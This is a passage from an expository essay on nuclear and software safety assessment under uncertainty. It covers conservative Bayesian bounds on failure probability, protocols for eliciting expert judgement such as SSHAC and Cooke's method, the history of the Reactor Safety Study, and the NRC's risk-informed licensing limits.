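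For the protection system with 1% doubt, suppose the assessor is sure that the pfd is no worse than one in a hundred even if her main claim is false. This backup claim lowers the bound before testing from 0.0101 to about 0.0002. It stops making a difference after about 100 clean demands, because the record alone then makes a pfd worse than one in a hundred hard to believe.

### What the assessor still has to judge

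Under CBI, x, y and the test record determine the bound, so the assessor can't improve it by choosing a convenient curve. But x and y are still her opinions, and an applicant can skew them. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. They add that the assessor should then temper this figure out of caution about the data, which also takes judgement.

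A wrong x has the largest effect when the test is short. Suppose a regulator approves any protection system whose bound falls to 1.5 failures in 10,000 demands. With y = 10⁻⁴ and x = 0.01, this takes only 74 clean demands, and a system that fails once in a hundred demands passes 48% of the time. If only 1% of the submitted systems are that bad, as the assessor's doubt implies, then about 0.5% of the approved ones are too. If half of the submitted systems are that bad, so are about a third of the approved ones. A frequentist test for the same limit would need about 20,000 clean demands and would almost never approve such a system. CBI shortens the test by relying on the assessor's 99% confidence, which the regulator cannot check from the test.

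CBI also usually assumes, as classical testing does, that the test demands match those the system will meet in use, that the testers notice every failure, and that each demand succeeds or fails independently of the others. According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier work by Salako and Xingyu Zhao found that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. None of these assumptions is part of the prior, so using the worst-case prior gives no protection if one of them is false.

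### Have regulators accepted it?

It is not clear that any regulator has yet approved a system on the basis of a CBI argument. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini wrote in 2024 that regulators know safety claims may be wrong and prepare for this by monitoring new systems and introducing them in small numbers. They found hardly any technical work on how to account for this doubt in the risk assessment, and said their own method needed more applied research.

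Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for both kinds of evidence that CBI combines, but assesses them separately. Its guide for inspectors requires an operator to show that the software was developed to a high standard and to have independent specialists examine the finished product. The guide relies mainly on deterministic methods for software, with statistical testing as possible support. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, it mentions about 46,000 failure-free tests, which is the classical figure, calculated without regard to the quality of development. It also treats 10⁻⁴ as the best pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

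These cautious figures cause trouble in a PRA, where most of the other failure rates are best estimates. If analysts enter a pessimistic value for the software alone, software failures can dominate the results and hide other weaknesses in the plant. A research report that ONR commissioned from consultants found no accepted method for making a best estimate of software reliability. One option it describes is to lower the required confidence from 99% to 50%. About 7,000 tests without a failure would then support a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and analysts could enter a system that had already passed 46,000 in the model at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

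An analyst who uses the 50% figure as a best estimate is treating it as a degree of belief, though it may look like a purely classical result. The figure is very nearly the median of the posterior distribution that a uniform prior produces from the same record. The mean of that distribution is higher, at about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the Jeffreys prior would give a mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Where operators lack such tests, they have sometimes lowered the failure probability they assign to the software after years of good service. The consultants say that EDF, which runs Britain's older nuclear stations, based its reductions on judgement.

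## Expert opinion gathered under a protocol

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few numbers from an assessor, but each is still an opinion. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such probabilities from specialists. It leaves a record, so an auditor can see who gave the opinion, what question they answered, what they had read beforehand and why they chose that number.

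*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a report for the NRC, describes the usual steps for choosing experts. The organisers invite interested parties to nominate experts, and an independent panel can then choose among the nominees on written criteria, including having no stake in the result. The rule against having a stake can exclude the person who knows most. In NUREG-1150, a large study of reactor accidents, an employee of a pump manufacturer had information that the experts lacked. The organisers let the employee testify to the expert panel but not sit on it.

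The experts then learn to express their beliefs as probabilities, which few of them have done before. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) cites several studies that found no strong difference between experts and less expert people at this task. Where studies did find a difference, knowledge of statistics mattered more than knowledge of the subject. Trainers also warn about anchoring, the tendency to start from a best guess and stay too close to it. To counter this, Winkler and colleagues advise asking about the extremes first, although one experiment they review found better results when people started from the middle.

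Each question should concern something observable, at least in principle. A computer model of groundwater may contain a single number for the spacing of cracks in the rock, but real cracks vary in length and direction, so nobody could measure that number. The interviewer should instead ask about a measurable property, such as how easily water passes through the rock, and derive the model's number from the answer. A common check is whether a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could answer the question without asking for clarification. She would have to ask what "reliable" means in "How reliable is this pump?", but she could answer "How many of its next 1,000 starts will fail?" once the interviewer had defined a failed start.

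Experts often discuss the evidence together but give their probabilities separately, so that a forceful colleague cannot settle the answer. They also write down their reasons, which helps the auditor and may improve their probabilities. In an experiment by Koriat and others, people who listed reasons for and against their answers became better calibrated, almost entirely because of the reasons against. The analysts then combine the judgements, keep the individual ones on file and submit the whole record for review.

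Winkler and colleagues regard judgement as a complement to experiments, models and observation, not a substitute. NRC staff took the same position in their 1996 guidance on nuclear waste repositories. They thought formal elicitation might be warranted when data could not reasonably be obtained, when large uncertainties affected whether a repository complied with the rules, when several models fitted the data, or when someone had to judge whether an assumption was cautious enough.

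### The experts in NUREG-1150

NUREG-1150 updated the Reactor Safety Study by estimating the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Its analysts consulted experts on questions where calculations and experiments were inconclusive, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. A review panel under William Kastenberg examined the first draft in 1987 and 1988 and called the polling of experts "seriously flawed". The staff redesigned the procedure and repeated the elicitation for a second draft in 1989.

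A committee under Herbert Kouts then reviewed the new version. Its members included Apostolakis and Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study. Taylor (1990) sent the committee's report to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The report describes seven panels of experts, one on how accidents damage the core and six on what happens afterwards. The experts attended training and technical briefings, studied the material for several weeks, and gave their distributions in private sessions with a trained interviewer. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and drew values from them repeatedly to calculate a range for the risk.

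Kouts's committee preferred expert opinion gathered under a protocol to the usual practice, in which analysts made informal judgements and did not always document them well. But it considered elicitation less defensible than a validated calculation, and it worried that the results might not be reproducible. The panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience. Many experts also had to produce several thousand numbers each and give reasons for them.

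The record had gaps. Only one of three experts gave a distribution for whether a hot coolant pipe would fail during an accident. The other two said, roughly, that the pipe would always fail if it stayed hot for long enough, and the committee could not see how the analysts had included these statements in an average. Another panel had estimated when a containment would fail if the pressure rose over hours. The staff later extended its answers to pressure that rose within seconds, without going back to the experts. The committee was also uneasy that the study relied on opinion for the failure of pump seals, because engineers could settle that question by experiment.

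The most serious problem concerned earthquakes. NUREG-1150 used two sets of estimates of how strongly the ground would shake at a plant, one from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. EPRI's scientists agreed on weights for three models based on how well each fitted the data. Livermore asked five scientists to weight eight models independently and averaged their answers. Four of the five gave one model a weight of zero. The fifth, who had created that model, gave it all the weight, so it received 20% of the total. According to Taylor, this was the main reason Livermore's estimates were consistently higher and more uncertain than EPRI's.

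The two sets of estimates had reasonably consistent medians but very different means. To see why, suppose four experts put the yearly chance of an accident at one in a million and a fifth puts it at one in 10,000. The median is one in a million, but the mean is about one in 48,000. A regulator who uses the mean is relying almost entirely on the fifth expert. She may be right, and ignoring her could be dangerous, but the regulator would want to know how much the result depends on her estimate.

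The committee still thought NUREG-1150 was a good report and recommended publishing it promptly, but warned that anyone who reused the experts' numbers should know their limitations.

### The SSHAC procedure for earthquake hazard

The dispute between Livermore and EPRI led the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its procedure in 1997. The committee concluded that many of the difficulties in such studies came from how the work was organised rather than from the seismology. Its main remedy was to separate two roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator must weigh all the models, including her own, against the evidence. By these definitions, the fifth Livermore scientist had acted as a proponent when the study needed an evaluator.

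A SSHAC study is carried out at one of four levels. At Level 1, a technical integrator reviews the literature and assigns weights to the models. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the scientists who proposed the models or hold relevant data. Level 3 brings those scientists together in workshops, where they argue in front of the integrator's team. At Level 4, a panel of evaluators makes separate judgements, and a facilitator combines them. The sponsor chooses the level based on how complex and disputed the question is and how much depends on the answer.

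At the higher levels, the first workshop typically identifies the important issues and the available data. At the second workshop, proponents defend rival models. At the third, the evaluators see how their preliminary judgements affect the estimated hazard and may revise those judgements. Peer reviewers follow the study from the start, so they can object while there is still time to change it.

SSHAC asked the evaluators to represent the range of views that the wider informed scientific community would hold if it had studied the same evidence, not to report a vote. The NRC's 2012 guidance changed this goal to representing the range of technically defensible interpretations, which ties the result more closely to the data. Under either goal, the evaluators must assemble the existing data before they assign weights, and they must justify the weights in writing. The procedure gives a regulator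 a detailed record of the reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the evaluators are good at stating probabilities.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes it as a way to get additional evidence on questions that existing data and models cannot adequately answer. The experts answer those questions and a set of calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts know them or will learn them later.

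In a study of food poisoning, for example, the analysts asked experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert typically gives a median for such a quantity and two outer values that form a 90% interval. She thinks the true number has a 5% chance of being below the lower value and a 5% chance of being above the upper one.

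Suppose an expert gives ten such intervals and only five contain the truth. If she were calibrated and the questions were independent, the probability of five or fewer successes would be

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 5,

or about 0.0016. One could hardly put that down to bad luck. The word "independent" matters here, though. If all ten questions concern the same kind of pump and she has misunderstood how that pump works, one mistake could account for all five misses.

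Cooke's own score also checks how the answers fall around the medians. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If a fraction sᵢ of the N true values falls in a range that should contain pᵢ, the mismatch is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For a calibrated expert and enough questions, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. If the expert's ten true values fall 2, 3, 2 and 3 in the four ranges, the mismatch is 10.6 and her score is about 0.014. This is higher than 0.0016 because the test also includes her medians, which split the true values evenly, with five on each side.

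A colleague with 0, 5, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals has an accuracy score of about 0.68. An expert can also score well by giving very wide intervals, so the method multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Even if the first expert's information score is twice her colleague's, the colleague receives about 24 times as much weight. The method can also give zero weight to experts below a minimum accuracy score, though their answers and reasons stay on file.

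The analysts then have to combine the experts' distributions, not just the numbers the experts gave. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that spans 0 to 11 and preserves the disagreement.

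In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues recall that experts and analysts often spend longer agreeing on good calibration questions than writing them.

### The European food-safety guidance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published guidance on eliciting expert judgement in 2014. Under this guidance, assessors start from systematically reviewed evidence and consult experts when that evidence is too limited to supply the numbers a risk model needs. A working group defines the problem, a steering group selects the experts and the method, and a separate elicitation group questions the experts. Written reports then record the result and how the groups reached it.

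EFSA allows three methods: Cooke's, Delphi and Sheffield. In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In the Sheffield method, experts first make separate judgements, then discuss them and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Because this observer is imaginary, a second panel could reasonably disagree about what the observer would think.

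| | SSHAC, Level 4 | Cooke's method | EFSA's Sheffield option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' task | Weigh rival models | Give 5%, 50% and 95% values | Give a range, median and quartiles |
| Contact between experts | Workshops before and after judging | Often separate interviews | Discussion after separate judgements |
| Combination | Equal weights where possible | Weights from test scores | Distribution agreed by the group |
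| Test on known answers | No | Yes | No |

EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty covers all of the agency's scientific assessments, including those that do not use formal elicitation. Assessors must identify the sources of uncertainty and, as far as they can, express their combined effect as a probability or a range of probabilities. They must describe whatever they cannot quantify and state their assumptions about it, much as Aven and Zio recommended. The guidance also gives fixed meanings to words, so "unlikely" means a probability between 10% and 33%, and "almost impossible", the lowest category, means anything below 1%. One chance in 200 and one in a million therefore get the same label, though this may be precise enough for many questions about food.

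### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Experts usually give intervals that are too narrow. In a study of space systems that Winkler and colleagues review, ten experts each gave 90% intervals for eight quantities. The true value fell outside 35 of the 80 intervals, compared with about eight expected from calibrated experts. Cooke asked eleven specialists 36 questions each about how gases disperse in the atmosphere, and all eleven failed a test of calibration. He warned that the questions were not independent, so the test may have made the specialists look worse than they were.

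Larger collections of studies show similar results. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of Cooke's method were statistically accurate. In a later collection of 49 studies and 530 experts by Cooke and colleagues, about three quarters of the experts scored so low that a calibrated expert would do as badly less than 5% of the time. An unscored expert's 90% interval is therefore weak evidence that the quantity lies inside it.

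Experts who agree with one another may still be wrong. In a European exercise, eight teams estimated the failure probability of the same reactor's backup feedwater system. At first, their highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. The ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their qualitative analyses but still used separate fault trees. It fell to 9 when they used a common fault tree, and to nearly one when they also used common data. The final result was highly repeatable only because somebody had chosen the tree and the data for all the teams. Nobody knew the true failure probability, so the ability to repeat the result did not show that it was accurate.

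### Performance weights on fresh questions

A group's combined judgement can be better calibrated than most of its members, and Cooke claims that weighting them by their scores improves it further. Testing this claim on the same questions that set the weights would prove little. Ideally, analysts would test it against the answers to the real questions, but those rarely become available. Researchers therefore divide the calibration questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them.

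Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one question at a time from 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least nine wins about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later extended his approach to 40 studies and found that the weighted combination performed less well on fresh questions.

Cooke and colleagues instead set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions there are 45 splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 5.5 million times. In an earlier version with 33 studies, Colson and Cooke had found that performance weights scored higher in 26.

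These results are strong, but the combined score multiplies accuracy by information. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on the fresh questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Performance weighting had the higher combined score because its distributions were narrower. That is an advantage if they are still reliable, but a safety regulator may care more about missing the truth than about a wide interval. The regulator may also note that the method's inventor co-wrote the most favourable studies, though the data are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

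The statistician Kevin Wilson questioned whether an expert's score reflects lasting skill, since it could depend on tiredness or on which questions were asked. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning each panel's answers to imaginary experts, a thousand times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the original panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They conclude that experts differ in skill, though luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

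The weights in any one study can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general and not the particular combination it produces. An applicant who helps to choose the questions could therefore strongly influence whose opinion counts.

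### Questions that nobody can score

All of these tests use questions with known answers, so a regulator still has to assume that the experts' skill carries over to accidents that have never happened. Skill may not carry over even to a closely related task. Murphy and Winkler compared 17,514 forecasts of rain in Chicago with the weather that followed and found that the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Forecasters make such predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. But when another researcher asked forecasters for distributions of the temperature and rainfall over the next few days, an unfamiliar format, 30% of the true values fell in tails that should have contained 2%.

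Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the questions that matter if differences between experts depend on the circumstances of the calibration questions. The scores also provide little evidence about how well experts judge rare extremes. The studies that Colson and Cooke collected used between 7 and 17 calibration questions, enough to detect an expert whose 90% intervals miss half the time. But if an expert sets limits that she says the truth will exceed at most one time in a thousand, analysts would need about 3,000 questions without a single miss to confirm this with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

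For some events, it is hard to think of a relevant calibration question. Winkler and colleagues expected human intrusion, such as people digging into the site, to be the largest source of risk at a waste repository in New Mexico, although scientists had spent most of their effort on the site's geology and hydrology. The analysts could score a panel's estimates of how often companies drill for oil or water today, but estimating what people will do at the site thousands of years from now is a very different task.

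## Nuclear licensing and probabilistic risk assessment

For decades, the NRC has used experts' estimates of the probability of accidents that have never happened, although nobody can check those estimates against a record of such accidents. It treats them as one consideration among several, a position it reached slowly and after publicly backing away from an earlier one.

Early reactor designers could not calculate the chance of a serious accident, so regulators relied on deterministic requirements, rules that a design must meet whatever the estimated probability of failure. These rules covered only accidents that engineers considered credible. For example, designs had to allow for a loss of grid power but not for a meteor strike (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history published by the NRC).

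In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published a study of the worst accident that a large plant might have. Its experts could estimate the consequences but not the odds. Some refused to give a probability at all, because doing so would encourage the idea that it could be known. For an update in the mid-1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The commission saw that such numbers would not help and did not publish the update.

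### The Reactor Safety Study

Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update in 1970. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that a shortage of data might make the results inaccurate. More than 50 people worked on the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the newly formed NRC published in October 1975. They examined two reactors in detail and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of five.

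The analysts found that accidents were more frequent than engineers had expected but that most would do less harm. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe, but the study showed that small leaks and the loss of all electrical power deserved more attention.

Officials presented the results with more confidence than the analysis could support. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Critics objected that anyone can calculate the odds of a poker hand, but the odds of an accident were highly uncertain. In 1977, Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel included earlier critics and defenders of the study.

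### The Lewis review

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated frequency of core melts was too high or too low, but were certain that the analysts had greatly understated its uncertainty. They thought an uncertainty factor of five was too small but declined to propose another number.

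Lewis and colleagues sided with the analysts on subjective probabilities, calling their use necessary and appropriate provided that analysts labelled them clearly and stated their limits. The study could not have reached any quantitative conclusion about failures without them. Lewis and colleagues compared these judgements to racetrack odds, which agree remarkably well with the results over many races. They also pointed out that engineers had judged individual steps in an accident, usually ones involving equipment they knew, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt as a whole.

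Lewis and colleagues recognised that the racetrack comparison fails where there is no experience to correct people's opinions, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to identify such cases and to treat conclusions that depended on them with extra caution.

Their chapter on statistics does not discuss Bayesian methods by name, but it accepts a formula that any Bayesian would recognise:

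P = Σ P(M) × Q(M).

Here M is a model of how a system fails, P(M) is the failure probability calculated from that model, and Q(M) is the analysts' degree of belief that the model is right. The formula averages P(M) over the prior Q(M). Lewis and colleagues accepted the formula but objected to how the study had chosen Q.

The worst example was an estimate of the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut down a boiling-water reactor, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods fail independently, the answer is 10⁻¹². For an upper bound, the analysts assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. They then took the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, 10⁻⁹, which assumes that belief follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on that scale). Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness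 of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary bell curve centred between the same bounds gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

Another problem with the midpoint is that it gives the median of a log-normal distribution, while the formula requires the mean. If the two bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the upper bound because a small probability of very large values dominates the average.

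Operating experience offered a better estimate. Engineers testing a reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years at American and foreign plants. That is a rate of about 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when the plant needs it is

0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006,

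four or five times the study's figure. This estimate also takes some judgement, since someone had to decide that a fault found during a test in Germany counted as a failure. But another assessor can look up the event and repeat the division.

The analysts had fitted log-normal curves to nearly all their data, sometimes badly, but Lewis and colleagues thought this unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They were more concerned that the analysts had extended results from two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that, in the boiling-water reactor the analysts had studied, cut the calculated chance of one type of core melt by a factor of ten.

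The panel disagreed about accidents that the study might have missed. Some members thought that unidentified accidents would raise the estimated risk by at most a small factor, because nobody had found an important new one since 1975. Others had a nagging feeling that one would be found. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already established.

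Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC generally avoid using PRA to find absolute probabilities unless adequate data existed and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. Where data were lacking, analysts could still map the possible accidents and give bounds. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the risk figures.

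### Three Mile Island and the 1995 policy

Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks as an important source of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not giving such leaks enough attention. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA.

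The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its estimate of their frequency. If American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one core melt was about 2.5% at the study's central estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 12% at the upper end of its range, one per 4,000. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it gave the NRC little reason to trust the central estimate. In 1985 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cautioned against making such estimates the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions.

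The NRC adopted a general policy on PRA ten years later. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data supported it, as a complement to the deterministic requirements. It also called for estimates to be as realistic as practicable and for the supporting data to be open to the public. Staff could use PRA to remove needless caution from the rules and to justify new requirements, but plant owners had to follow the existing rules until the NRC changed them.

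The commissioners argued that PRA had exposed uncertainties rather than created them. Earlier regulators also had limited knowledge and tried to compensate with strict rules, which relied on unstated probabilities. For example, designers did not have to plan for a ruptured reactor vessel because regulators thought a rupture too improbable. The rules also required safety systems to cope with any single failure, whereas a PRA covers several failures at once, including those with a common cause.

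The policy does not depend on any particular probability being accurate. The NRC kept its principle of defence in depth, under which safety must not depend entirely on any single part of a plant's design, maintenance or operation. If analysts underestimate the chance of core damage, the reactor still has a containment building, and an inspector can check that it is sound.

### A decision under Regulatory Guide 1.174

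The policy applies most directly when the owner of an operating plant asks to change its licence, for example to test a standby pump every three months instead of every month. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how to justify such a request. Owners may use another method, but they must show that their analysis is good enough for the decision.

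The guide has five principles:

- The change must comply with current regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption.
- It must be consistent with defence in depth.
- It must leave sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk must be small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The owner must monitor the effects of the change.

The NRC can therefore refuse the new test schedule if it leaves too small a safety margin, even when the PRA shows almost no added risk.

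To apply the principle on risk, the NRC looks mainly at core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. It regards an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ as very small and will normally consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner must show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. Accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early have similar limits that are ten times lower.

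These limits come from safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, which hold the added risk to the public to 0.1% of the other risks people face. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of fatal cancer, and the frequency of large early releases for the risk of prompt death. The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases and still kept the public adequately protected. It chose the stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems still emerge even in a mature industry.

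The owner's PRA gives a probability distribution for the increase, and the NRC compares the mean of that distribution with the limits. The width of the distribution can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose the analysts' median estimate for the new pump schedule is an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and their uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution. If the 95th percentile is k times the median m, then

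mean = m × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645.

The table shows the result for four values of k.

| 95th percentile divided by median (k) | Mean increase per year | Chance that the increase exceeds 10⁻⁶ | Position under the NRC's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 24% | Very small |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | Total must be below 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 37% | Total must be below 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | Not normally considered |

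If the plant's total core damage frequency is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the request meets the limits with k = 5 but not with k = 10. Lewis and colleagues considered a factor of 5 too small for the Reactor Safety Study. With either value of k, the analysts have the same median and think the true increase is probably below 10⁻⁶.

The mean is a sensible choice for a regulator who wants to limit the expected number of accidents, because it counts the unlikely cases in which the change turns out to be far more dangerous than the analysts thought. If the NRC used medians, the width of the curve would make no difference, and the owner would have no reason to report how uncertain the analysts were. But using means gives an overconfident analyst a lower number, and experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow, which favours the applicant. A reviewer can check the formula quickly, but finding out whether k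 should be 5 or 10 takes knowledge of the pump, and possibly of the people who judged it.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The curve in this example covers only the uncertainty that the analysts put into it. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) distinguish three kinds of epistemic uncertainty in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855) and ask plant owners to handle each differently.

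Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts describe each number by a distribution, often starting from one of the standard priors for component data, and combine the distributions to get a curve for the final risk. They have to take care when several components share the same unknown rate. Suppose two generators of the same design each fail to start with probability φ, and the analyst doesn't know φ exactly. Even if the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is the average of φ², not the square of the average:

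E[φ²] = (E[φ])² + Var(φ).

In the earlier plant model, each generator had a mean failure probability of 0.005, and multiplying the means gave one chance in 40,000 that both would fail. If the analyst's uncertainty about φ is log-normal with k = 10, the correct probability is about seven times higher, or one in 5,600, because if she has underestimated φ for one generator, she has underestimated it for the other too. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and expect owners to assess whether it matters to the result. Bad fuel and repeated maintenance errors are separate effects that would raise the probability further.

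Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as leakage through a reactor coolant pump's seals. The analysts usually pick one model for the PRA. Drouin and colleagues want them to identify which of these choices could change the decision. In the pump-test example, suppose the PRA gives a mean increase of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, but a rival model of seal leakage would triple it to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of model affects whether the request meets the limit, so the owner has to address it directly, for instance by refining the analysis, adding a compensating safety measure or narrowing the request. If the rival model would raise the increase only to 9 × 10⁻⁷, the NRC doesn't need to know which model is right.

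The test is useful because it turns an argument about degrees of belief into a calculation that another assessor can repeat, but assessors must still decide which rival models deserve consideration. Drouin and colleagues regard a method as credible if specialists with relevant knowledge and experience would broadly accept its technical basis. Justice Stevens applied a similar standard to cautious assumptions in the benzene case.

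Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. A PRA might omit fires or accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down. Owners can sometimes show that the omission is harmless by using a pessimistic calculation. If fires could add at most 10⁻⁷ to an increase of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, the owner can show that the total is below the limit of 10⁻⁶ without building a detailed fire model. If fires could add as much as 5 × 10⁻⁷, the total could exceed the limit, and the owner must do more analysis.

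This approach works only for omissions that the analysts know about, because they cannot calculate a bound for an accident that nobody has imagined. For unforeseen accidents, the NRC relies on the principles that do not involve the PRA's numbers, namely defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring after the change.

### The charge that margins were cut

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in 2000 that the NRC was allowing plant owners to cut safety margins based on incomplete risk studies. The group complained that the studies assumed plants met all their safety requirements, ageing caused no damage and reactor vessels could not fail. Owners nevertheless used the results to reduce tests and inspections of safety equipment.

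The NRC had answered similar complaints when it adopted its 1995 policy. One commenter thought the draft was biased towards deregulation. The commissioners replied that they intended to concentrate on what mattered most for safety, not to replace defence in depth with PRA. They answered a complaint about the lack of standards by saying they would require the quality of a PRA to match its proposed use. They had already conceded that the industry's recently completed studies did not provide a full basis for regulatory decisions.

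Standards and outside review have since become part of the process. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains that when an owner's PRA meets a consensus standard and passes a peer review, NRC staff can spend less time on an in-depth review and concentrate on the key assumptions and the problems the peer reviewers found. This makes the analysis more repeatable but also makes the NRC more dependent on the peer reviewers, whose procedures come partly from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

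Incomplete estimates do less harm in some decisions than in others. The limits on risk increases apply to the difference between the plant's risk before and after a change. If a PRA omits earthquakes and the change has no effect on how the plant responds to them, the omission cancels out. But if a PRA omits fires and a pump is needed mainly during fires, the PRA will show that testing the pump less often adds almost no risk. The critics' objection is strongest in cases like this, and the NRC's general assurance about defence in depth does not resolve it. The owner has to show that the omitted accidents do not affect the particular request.

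### The British limit on software claims

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, is stricter about software. Under its guide, it accepts no probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based safety system. The American limits apply to the plant's total risk and to increases in it, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets no comparable floor for an individual system.

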